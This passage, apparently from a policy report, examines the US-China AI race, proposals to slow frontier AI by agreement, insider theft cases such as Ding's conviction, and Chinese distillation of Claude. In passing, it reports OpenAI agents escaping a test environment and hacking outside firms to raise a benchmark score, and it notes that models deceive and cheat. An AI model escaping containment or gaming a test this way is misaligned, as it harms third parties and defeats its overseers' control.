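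The paper also questions Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make the world safe afterwards. For the plan to work, China would have to let America pull ahead and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to care about safety once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

### The reply from China's conduct

People who believe in the race say actions matter more than rhetoric. Chinese companies have spent heavily and copied American models on a large scale, and Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than many Americans expected. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but says it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It describes Chinese work on several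 routes to AGI at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world.

Critics can answer that a country can compete in AI without racing to superintelligence. Copying is a cheap way to stay close behind, but a company can't take the lead by imitating the leader. Spending alone is weak evidence of such a race, because a country would also need chips and data centres to use AI in its factories. American controls would push China to build up its own chip industry whether or not it cared about superintelligence.

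This explains the copying better than it explains CSET's evidence. If China is funding several routes to AGI, it has some interest in getting there. It remains plausible that China has not started a crash programme to get there first, but that offers limited comfort, because a close follower could reach dangerous capabilities soon after the leader. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that America could keep superintelligence to itself any more than it kept the atomic bomb. Wang sees this as a reason to doubt that coming first would be decisive, but it also implies that China could be dangerous without racing.

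### Facts that would settle it

The claim about China's aims would be wrong if Beijing were secretly gathering a large share of the country's best chips for one project. Such a project would leave Chinese companies noticeably short of chips. They are already short, but American export controls are enough to explain the shortage.

The claim about American companies matters only if fear of one another drives their decisions more than fear of China does. Their release dates and the reasons they give for cutting tests short could show whether it does, although executives have an obvious motive to blame China.

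The claim that talk of a race provokes one is the hardest to test. It requires that Chinese leaders prefer mutual restraint, and that American words and controls change their plans more than progress in AI does. China's main plan for applying AI doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, while the five-year plan published in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for it. Chinese planners may have been reacting to Washington or to how much AI models had improved.

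## The case for slowing down, alone or by agreement

Some people accept that China is a serious competitor in AI and still want American companies to slow down. Many of them work at those companies. They disagree about how much time safety work needs, and therefore about whether the United States can slow down for that long alone or needs a deal with China.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 of them had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that companies and countries are "under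 intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

The lab employees who signed the open letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But they had a recent reason to worry: a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. According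 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

The letter gave little evidence for its claims, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, looked for some. It found good support for the claim that AI is taking over AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. In one Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem, its models achieved a 97 percent improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar time. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. The research organisation METR, using a simple forecast, projects that AI will do over 99 percent of the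 work by 2032.

It was less clear whether automation was already speeding up progress. IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no acceleration as of August. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend. IFP found the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and called "pacing" a vague word. It proposed an if-then rule under which the government would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed the threshold would then have reason to move chips and staff into safety work or into selling its existing models. AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

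### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn from them if they had time. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

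His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed to this alone, although every evaluator is also one more insider who could leak.
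2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei sets a limit on what democracies can do before the third step succeeds. As Bauschard reports, he thinks they can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Some arithmetic shows how tight this is. Suppose America leads by *L* months and continues at a fraction *f* of full speed. Suppose also that a share *d* of Chinese progress comes from copying American advances, so that this share slows down when America does. China then moves at 1 − *d*(1 − *f*) of its former speed, and it catches up after

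$$T = \frac{L}{(1-f)(1-d)}\ \text{months}$$

If China copies nothing, Americans with a six-month lead can work at half speed for a year, or at 80 percent of full speed for two and a half years, before China catches up. Either way they gain only six months in total, well short of Amodei's year or two. If half of China's progress comes from copying, they gain twelve months, but nobody has measured the actual share, *d*. The leader therefore loses less ground by slowing down when the follower depends on copying, at least while the copies arrive late.

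Amodei wants to use chip controls to increase *L*, which complicates his third step. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Americans objected to the second step because competitors who agree to limit what they produce look like a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public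 when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal, which may be reassuring or alarming, depending on how much one trusts the three men to set the rules.

### Part 2: from promises to law

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed shifting much of the responsibility to the government. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of progress. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This partly answers Karpf's objection, because officials rather than competitors would make the final decision.

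The most specific new idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future ones. This would interrupt the loop in which each model quickly helps build a better one, but the company could still use older models for research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has delayed training its next model.

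In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model to estimate that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up, would cause delays of about two and four weeks respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement. If the estimates are roughly right, the delay would fit within the current American lead but fall well short of Amodei's year or two.

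### Pause first, then bargain

Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States needs China's agreement. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

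In July, the AI Futures Project published the deal it wants as a scenario called *AI 2040*. In this scenario, which the group calls Plan A, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The US and China stop training new models while they negotiate, then resume slowly under a shared limit on capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and spend years using it to work on safety before going further.

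The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries could check each other's compliance without relying on trust. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could send inspectors to all of them. They would also locate existing chips from sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres open to the other's auditors. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

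That estimate may be optimistic about China, since sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. More unusually, the plan would have China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, so that each could seize the other's or force their destruction if the deal collapsed.

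The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a treaty because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie than a loss. Beijing also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* points out that a treaty would therefore be harder to get if America lost its lead. Amodei would use that lead to gain time, while the AI Futures Project would use it mainly to bargain.

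The group also considered a longer and more complete halt, which it calls Plan S, but it worries that treaties don't last and that the race might restart in worse conditions. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before they fell apart. If China refuses any deal and seems determined to race, the group would fall back on Plan B, in which America resumes as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China down.

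### If China can steal the lead

Amodei's plan and Plan B are the most vulnerable to spying, because in both the size of the lead determines how long a slowdown can last. Suppose America is six months ahead and pauses for four. Without theft, it would still be two months ahead afterwards. But if China steals the newest weights on the first day of the pause and can run them, it starts level and has four months to move ahead. Stolen weights also stay useful for longer during a slowdown, because better models take longer to replace them.

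Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America can't rely on its lead now either. If China can take most of the lead overnight by stealing weights or secrets, or by copying models, the lead is "functionally illusory". Laboratories are not on course to stop a capable state, and Parrack thinks a slower pace would give them time to improve their defences. That is persuasive only if they improve them early in the slowdown, because the weights become more worth stealing as soon as it begins. Amodei wants companies to assess security risks whenever they start training a frontier model. IFP wants the government to agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in one of its own facilities.

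Under Plan A, companies in both countries would have to publish their algorithms, so nobody would have a reason to steal them. The weights of the best models would stay secret, because a hidden project that obtained them could start its own intelligence explosion. In the scenario, only two months separate AI that can do nearly all office work from superintelligence. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The AI Futures Project designed these measures mainly to stop AI from escaping, but they would also stop most thieves.

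### A gift to China?

The best-known objection came within days of Amodei's first essay, when President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy agreed, and argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Slowing down would hurt America in the race to superintelligence. Leavy thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, because people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once anyone can download its weights.

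Parrack's main reply on the first point is that America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival. Research doesn't split up perfectly among more chips, so Parrack estimates that this makes it only about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule:

$$\frac{v_{\text{US}}}{v_{\text{China}}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{US}}}{C_{\text{China}}}} = \sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$$

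where *v* is research speed and *C* is computing power. With equally good AI, the American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its chips and spend the rest on safety, security or customers.

The argument has weak points. The Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security implies a national advantage of about five to one, not nine to one. China could also pool its chips in one project, an objection Parrack considers. And if American laboratories already do research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing, yet Kimi K3 narrowed it. Copying may explain this, or computing power may matter less than Parrack thinks. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research.

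Parrack also replies that hurrying has already caused delays, an argument that doesn't depend on how strong China is. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these delays, though a company that slows down to prevent accidents can't know which ones it would otherwise have had.

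According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills on chips for that purpose. Graylin rejects the premise that China would keep going if America slowed down, and calls it a misunderstanding in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

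These replies do little to answer Leavy's point about open-weight models. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback and advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, partly because anyone can remove their safeguards. Under a deal, the same restriction would apply to Chinese companies. If America slowed down alone, Chinese companies could keep publishing weights and gain users around the world.

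### What each plan assumes

Every plan assumes that researchers can use extra time to make AI safer. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time researchers need, and no experiment has shown whether it is one year or ten. Studying today's models may also teach researchers less about superintelligence than both hope. Plan A allows for this by letting AI become more capable before the long stop, but more capable AI is also more dangerous if the controls fail.

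If China doesn't agree, Amodei's plan depends on much the same things as the case for staying ahead, and it also requires Washington to bind every American company.

The AI Futures Project's plan needs fewer assumptions about the lead and more about politics. China would have to prefer a monitored tie to a race with an uncertain outcome. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips, and the treaty would have to last more than a decade. The plan also assumes that American leaders choose wisely, although the project expects the leading AI companies to oppose them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an October poll that found 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But people who want slower progress may not want Chinese auditors in American data centres.

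The employees who signed the letter asked for much less, so their request requires fewer assumptions. It is worthwhile if a slowdown might one day be necessary and the tools take time to build. If Alexander is right that monitoring equipment would take one or two years, work started now would finish between late 2027 and late 2028, around the time the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to run without people.

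## Theft by insiders and hackers: what is proven

Plans for staying ahead of China, and most plans for slowing down, depend on how easily China can take what American laboratories have. American officials often describe theft as routine, but few cases have reached court. The best-documented is the case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted on 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out seven of those counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help China's government.

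### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges, he began copying files on 21 May 2022. He pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This method got around software meant to stop confidential data from leaving Google's network. Ding kept uploading for about a year.

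The files described Google's computing infrastructure, including the design of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and of its systems built from GPUs, the more common kind of AI chip. They also covered a custom network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips so that they work as one supercomputer. The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights. A Chinese company could not have made TPUs from these documents without a suitable chip factory, but some of what Google knew about coordinating chips would have been useful with other kinds of chip. Prosecutors told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

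Published counts of the stolen files vary because prosecutors found more over time and counted different things. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000. By the trial, the total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government argued that 105 of them were trade secrets. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to those 105 documents.

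### The ventures in China

Three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. Ding, who still worked for Google, went to China that October, stayed for five months and helped Rongshu raise money while he was there. Investors heard that he owned a fifth of the company.

By May 2023 he had started a company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. According to a company document, the plan was to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

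In November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan at an investor day in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that funds and trains start-ups. Google heard about the presentation and locked him out of its network. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Prosecutors said he lied to an investigator about having Google documents, and had a former intern scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

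Google caught Ding about 18 months after he began, and caught him because he had advertised. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases have similar features but are rarely so blatant.

### Two offences

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret.

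The two offences differ in what the thief must intend. Theft of trade secrets means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. It carries up to ten years in prison per count. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents or an organisation it controls. It carries up to 15 years per count and a much larger maximum fine.

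At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were hardly secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury took three hours to convict him on every count. He later asked for a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had removed potential jurors because of their Chinese descent. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found the prosecutors' other reasons for removing the jurors credible and denied the request.

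The evidence of a link to China's government dates from late 2023, when Ding applied to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. China uses such plans to offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Ding said in his application that his product would help China reach "the international level" in computing power. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also planned to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

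But Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023, and a thief must have criminal intent at the time of the theft. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, and that his December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

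On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that nothing at the trial had connected Ding's Chinese colleagues to the Chinese government or shown that Ding meant to give it any secrets. At most, he wrote, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The seven theft convictions stand. Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding stole the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

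Many web pages still describe this as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, repeating what an FBI official said the day after the verdict. Since August, however, Ding has been guilty only of theft.

### Why the difference matters

After the ruling, there is still good evidence that Ding hoped to sell to Chinese state bodies, but no public evidence that any of them sent him. His case therefore only weakly supports the claim that Beijing is systematically stealing from American laboratories. Chinese companies can benefit from stolen technology even if the state did not arrange the theft, and the state may benefit later if it buys their products or demands their help. But American policy towards China should depend partly on whether Beijing directs such thefts or merely fails to stop them.

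The case is more worrying for the laboratories. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If an amateur could take 14,000 pages over a year, a trained spy with the same access could presumably do at least as well. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that Ding's ineptitude also helped him in court, because it made it harder to prove that he intended to serve a foreign government.

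Economic espionage is hard to prove even when the defendant is owned by a foreign state, so the small number of convictions is a poor measure of how much espionage there is. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries, and it cannot bring the charges again (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

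### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, though the amount of the fine is uncertain. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Both are well below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

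On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesman calling trade-secret theft a serious threat to national security. Beijing objected strongly to the sanctions, which freeze any property the five hold under American jurisdiction and bar most dealings with them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that some transactions may continue until 19 January 2027 so that others can wind down their business with the five.

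These sanctions do not revive the espionage case. They rest on the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which lets the president punish foreigners for significant theft of American trade secrets without first proving anything to a jury, whether or not a foreign government was involved. An investment in Zhisuan also does not by itself prove that MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files.

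Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If he wins, even the theft may no longer count as proven in court.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The other prominent insider case is still only an accusation. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement, says someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The recordings were encrypted.

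Prosecutors accuse an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. They say security cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he was not allowed to enter. On 5 October, they say, he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, according to the complaint, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. His lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment.

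The accused is a Saudi citizen charged with illegal eavesdropping, which requires no link to a foreign state. Published accounts of the complaint describe no link to China, Saudi Arabia or any other state. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless lists the case among events that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying by governments. An employee might also bug executives to trade on inside information or sell it to a competitor.

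If the allegations are true, the hidden recording device was well suited to stealing algorithmic secrets, but it could not have copied a model. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. This suggests the models were not stolen, but it does not show what the executives discussed near the television.

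### False names and hacked companies

Anthropic has reported a different kind of insider threat, from job applicants using false identities. In the filing for its public share sale, the company says that such applicants have targeted it and that it expects this to continue. According to Constantin, the company also warns in the filing of states and competitors pressuring people who already work there. Companies list as many risks as they can in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence than most such warnings because it describes something that has already happened, and investors could sue if it were untrue.

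The applicants were not necessarily Chinese spies. In the best-known scheme of this kind, North Korean operatives take remote computing jobs under false names, send most of their pay to their government and can use their access to gather intelligence. In a June 2026 report, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike called North Korean hacking a major threat to technology firms, partly because of this scheme.

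The same report, which covered the year to the end of March 2026, named hackers linked to China as the biggest espionage threat to the technology sector. It found that both governments and criminals targeted that sector more than any other. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on such groups, said the threat extended to large frontier laboratories and smaller AI developers. The Chinese embassy dismissed the report and said China opposes hacking.

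CrowdStrike's "technology" sector includes hardware and chip makers, software companies, and computing services and consulting firms. Frontier laboratories are only a handful of the thousands of companies in it, and CrowdStrike named none of the victims, so its percentages can't show how often Chinese hackers have attacked a frontier laboratory. A count of intrusions also doesn't show what was stolen, since hackers can break into a network and leave without taking anything important. CrowdStrike's figures call for some caution because it sells protection against such attacks, although it sees far more of them than most outsiders do.

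The report is good evidence that Chinese hackers want what technology companies have. It would be surprising if they had ignored the laboratories, but that is an inference from their other targets.

### Has China stolen a frontier model?

No American laboratory or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Ding took documents about infrastructure. The hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 did not reach the models, and OpenAI knew of no link to China. The claim that foreign states regularly steal weights comes from unnamed insiders whom Gladstone AI interviewed. The American accusations of 2026 were mainly about distillation, which does not require the weights.

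Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The public posting revealed that leak, but a spy would try to keep the theft secret, and the laboratory might not notice it because it would still have its own copy.

How much the lack of a confirmed case proves depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Let *p* be the probability one would give to a theft before considering the silence, and let *c* be the chance that a theft, if it had happened, would be public by now. Assuming that nobody would confirm a theft that had not happened, the probability after taking the silence into account is

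$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a theft has occurred. If the chance *c* that a theft would become public is 90 percent, the lack of public reports should lower their estimate to about 9 percent. If *c* is 20 percent, their estimate should still be about 44 percent. The 50 percent and both values of *c* are illustrative. Nobody knows *c*, but the few known cases suggest that it may be low.

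A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and then someone reveals it. Google's software failed to detect Ding's uploads for a year. OpenAI noticed the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it only from the press, more than a year later. If a laboratory notices half of all thefts and the public learns of 40 percent of those, *c*, the share of thefts that become public, is 0.2.

Companies may keep quiet about a break-in because it could frighten customers and investors and invite lawsuits. Intelligence agencies have different reasons. An agency that learns of a theft by listening to Chinese communications could lose that source by announcing the theft, and it may prefer to watch what the thieves do next. The White House did publicly accuse Chinese actors of copying models in April 2026, but companies could find suspicious customers in their own records, and the accusation revealed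 much less about American spying.

The thefts that become public are also likely to be the clumsier ones. Google caught Ding after he had promoted its technology on stage, and OpenAI found a recorder plugged into a television. Skilled thieves are therefore underrepresented among known cases, but there is no way to calculate from those cases how many skilled thieves there are.

This is a reason to give little weight to the silence, but it isn't evidence that China has stolen weights. In the formula, the probability after silence is never higher than *p*. Someone who thinks China is too skilled to be caught may reasonably keep their original estimate, but needs some other reason to raise it.

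Chinese products provide a little more evidence. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so American laboratories can download them and compare them with their own, and a direct copy would be fairly easy to recognise. If Chinese companies regularly released stolen models, those models would also probably match new American ones within weeks, but most measurements put them four to eight months behind. Stolen weights are therefore unlikely to be a regular, direct source of China's commercial models.

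The comparison is much weaker evidence about secret use. A Chinese intelligence agency could run a stolen model for hacking without releasing it. A company could also train a new model on the answers of a stolen one, and the result might look like ordinary distillation.

Stolen weights are easier to notice than stolen documents because the files are much larger. Ding's 14,000 pages would probably fit in about a gigabyte, while the weights of the largest models take up thousands of times more. Stolen algorithmic secrets would be the hardest to trace, because they may fit on a single page and a Chinese laboratory that used them would look much like one that had discovered them itself.

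## Training Chinese models on American models' answers

Distillation copies a model by training another model on its answers, which can be done without a spy or a break-in. The public evidence for it is much stronger than for the theft of weights, but there is much less agreement on whether distillation counts as theft.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, a small "student" model learned to match all the probabilities of a large "teacher". Suppose that after some text *x* the teacher gives the token *y* a probability *P*(*y*|*x*) and the student gives it *Q*(*y*|*x*). Training then adjusts the student to reduce

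$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log Q(y \mid x)$$

Outsiders can't do this with American frontier models, because the companies don't reveal the full probabilities. A customer sees only the token that the teacher picked, and can only train the student to give that token a higher probability, which means reducing −log *Q*(*y*|*x*). Averaged over many answers, this is the same quantity that training on the full probabilities would reduce. A customer can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by asking more questions.

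A developer picks a skill that its model lacks, collects prompts that call for it and records the teacher model's answers. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it replies. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that American companies mostly hide these traces and that answers without them are very hard to train on. He thinks training on a teacher's answers helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

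Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights, and it can't replace reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly rely on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to generate these attempts itself. Generating them takes up most of the computing power, as Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a company can't avoid that computation by copying another model's answers. Lambert adds that answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

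The student's size matters too. DeepSeek trained several small models on the answers of its own R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their results. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

A distilled model may be able to overtake the model it was trained on, though some American officials think it can't. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." But Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

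Companies distil their own models all the time. Google distils its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Toner adds that academics also distil commercial models and that few people object. The companies object when someone uses their models' answers to build a competing product, which their terms of service forbid.

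### Anthropic's cases

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers.

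MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, and mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding, data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

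DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, made just over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total. It had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and give harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

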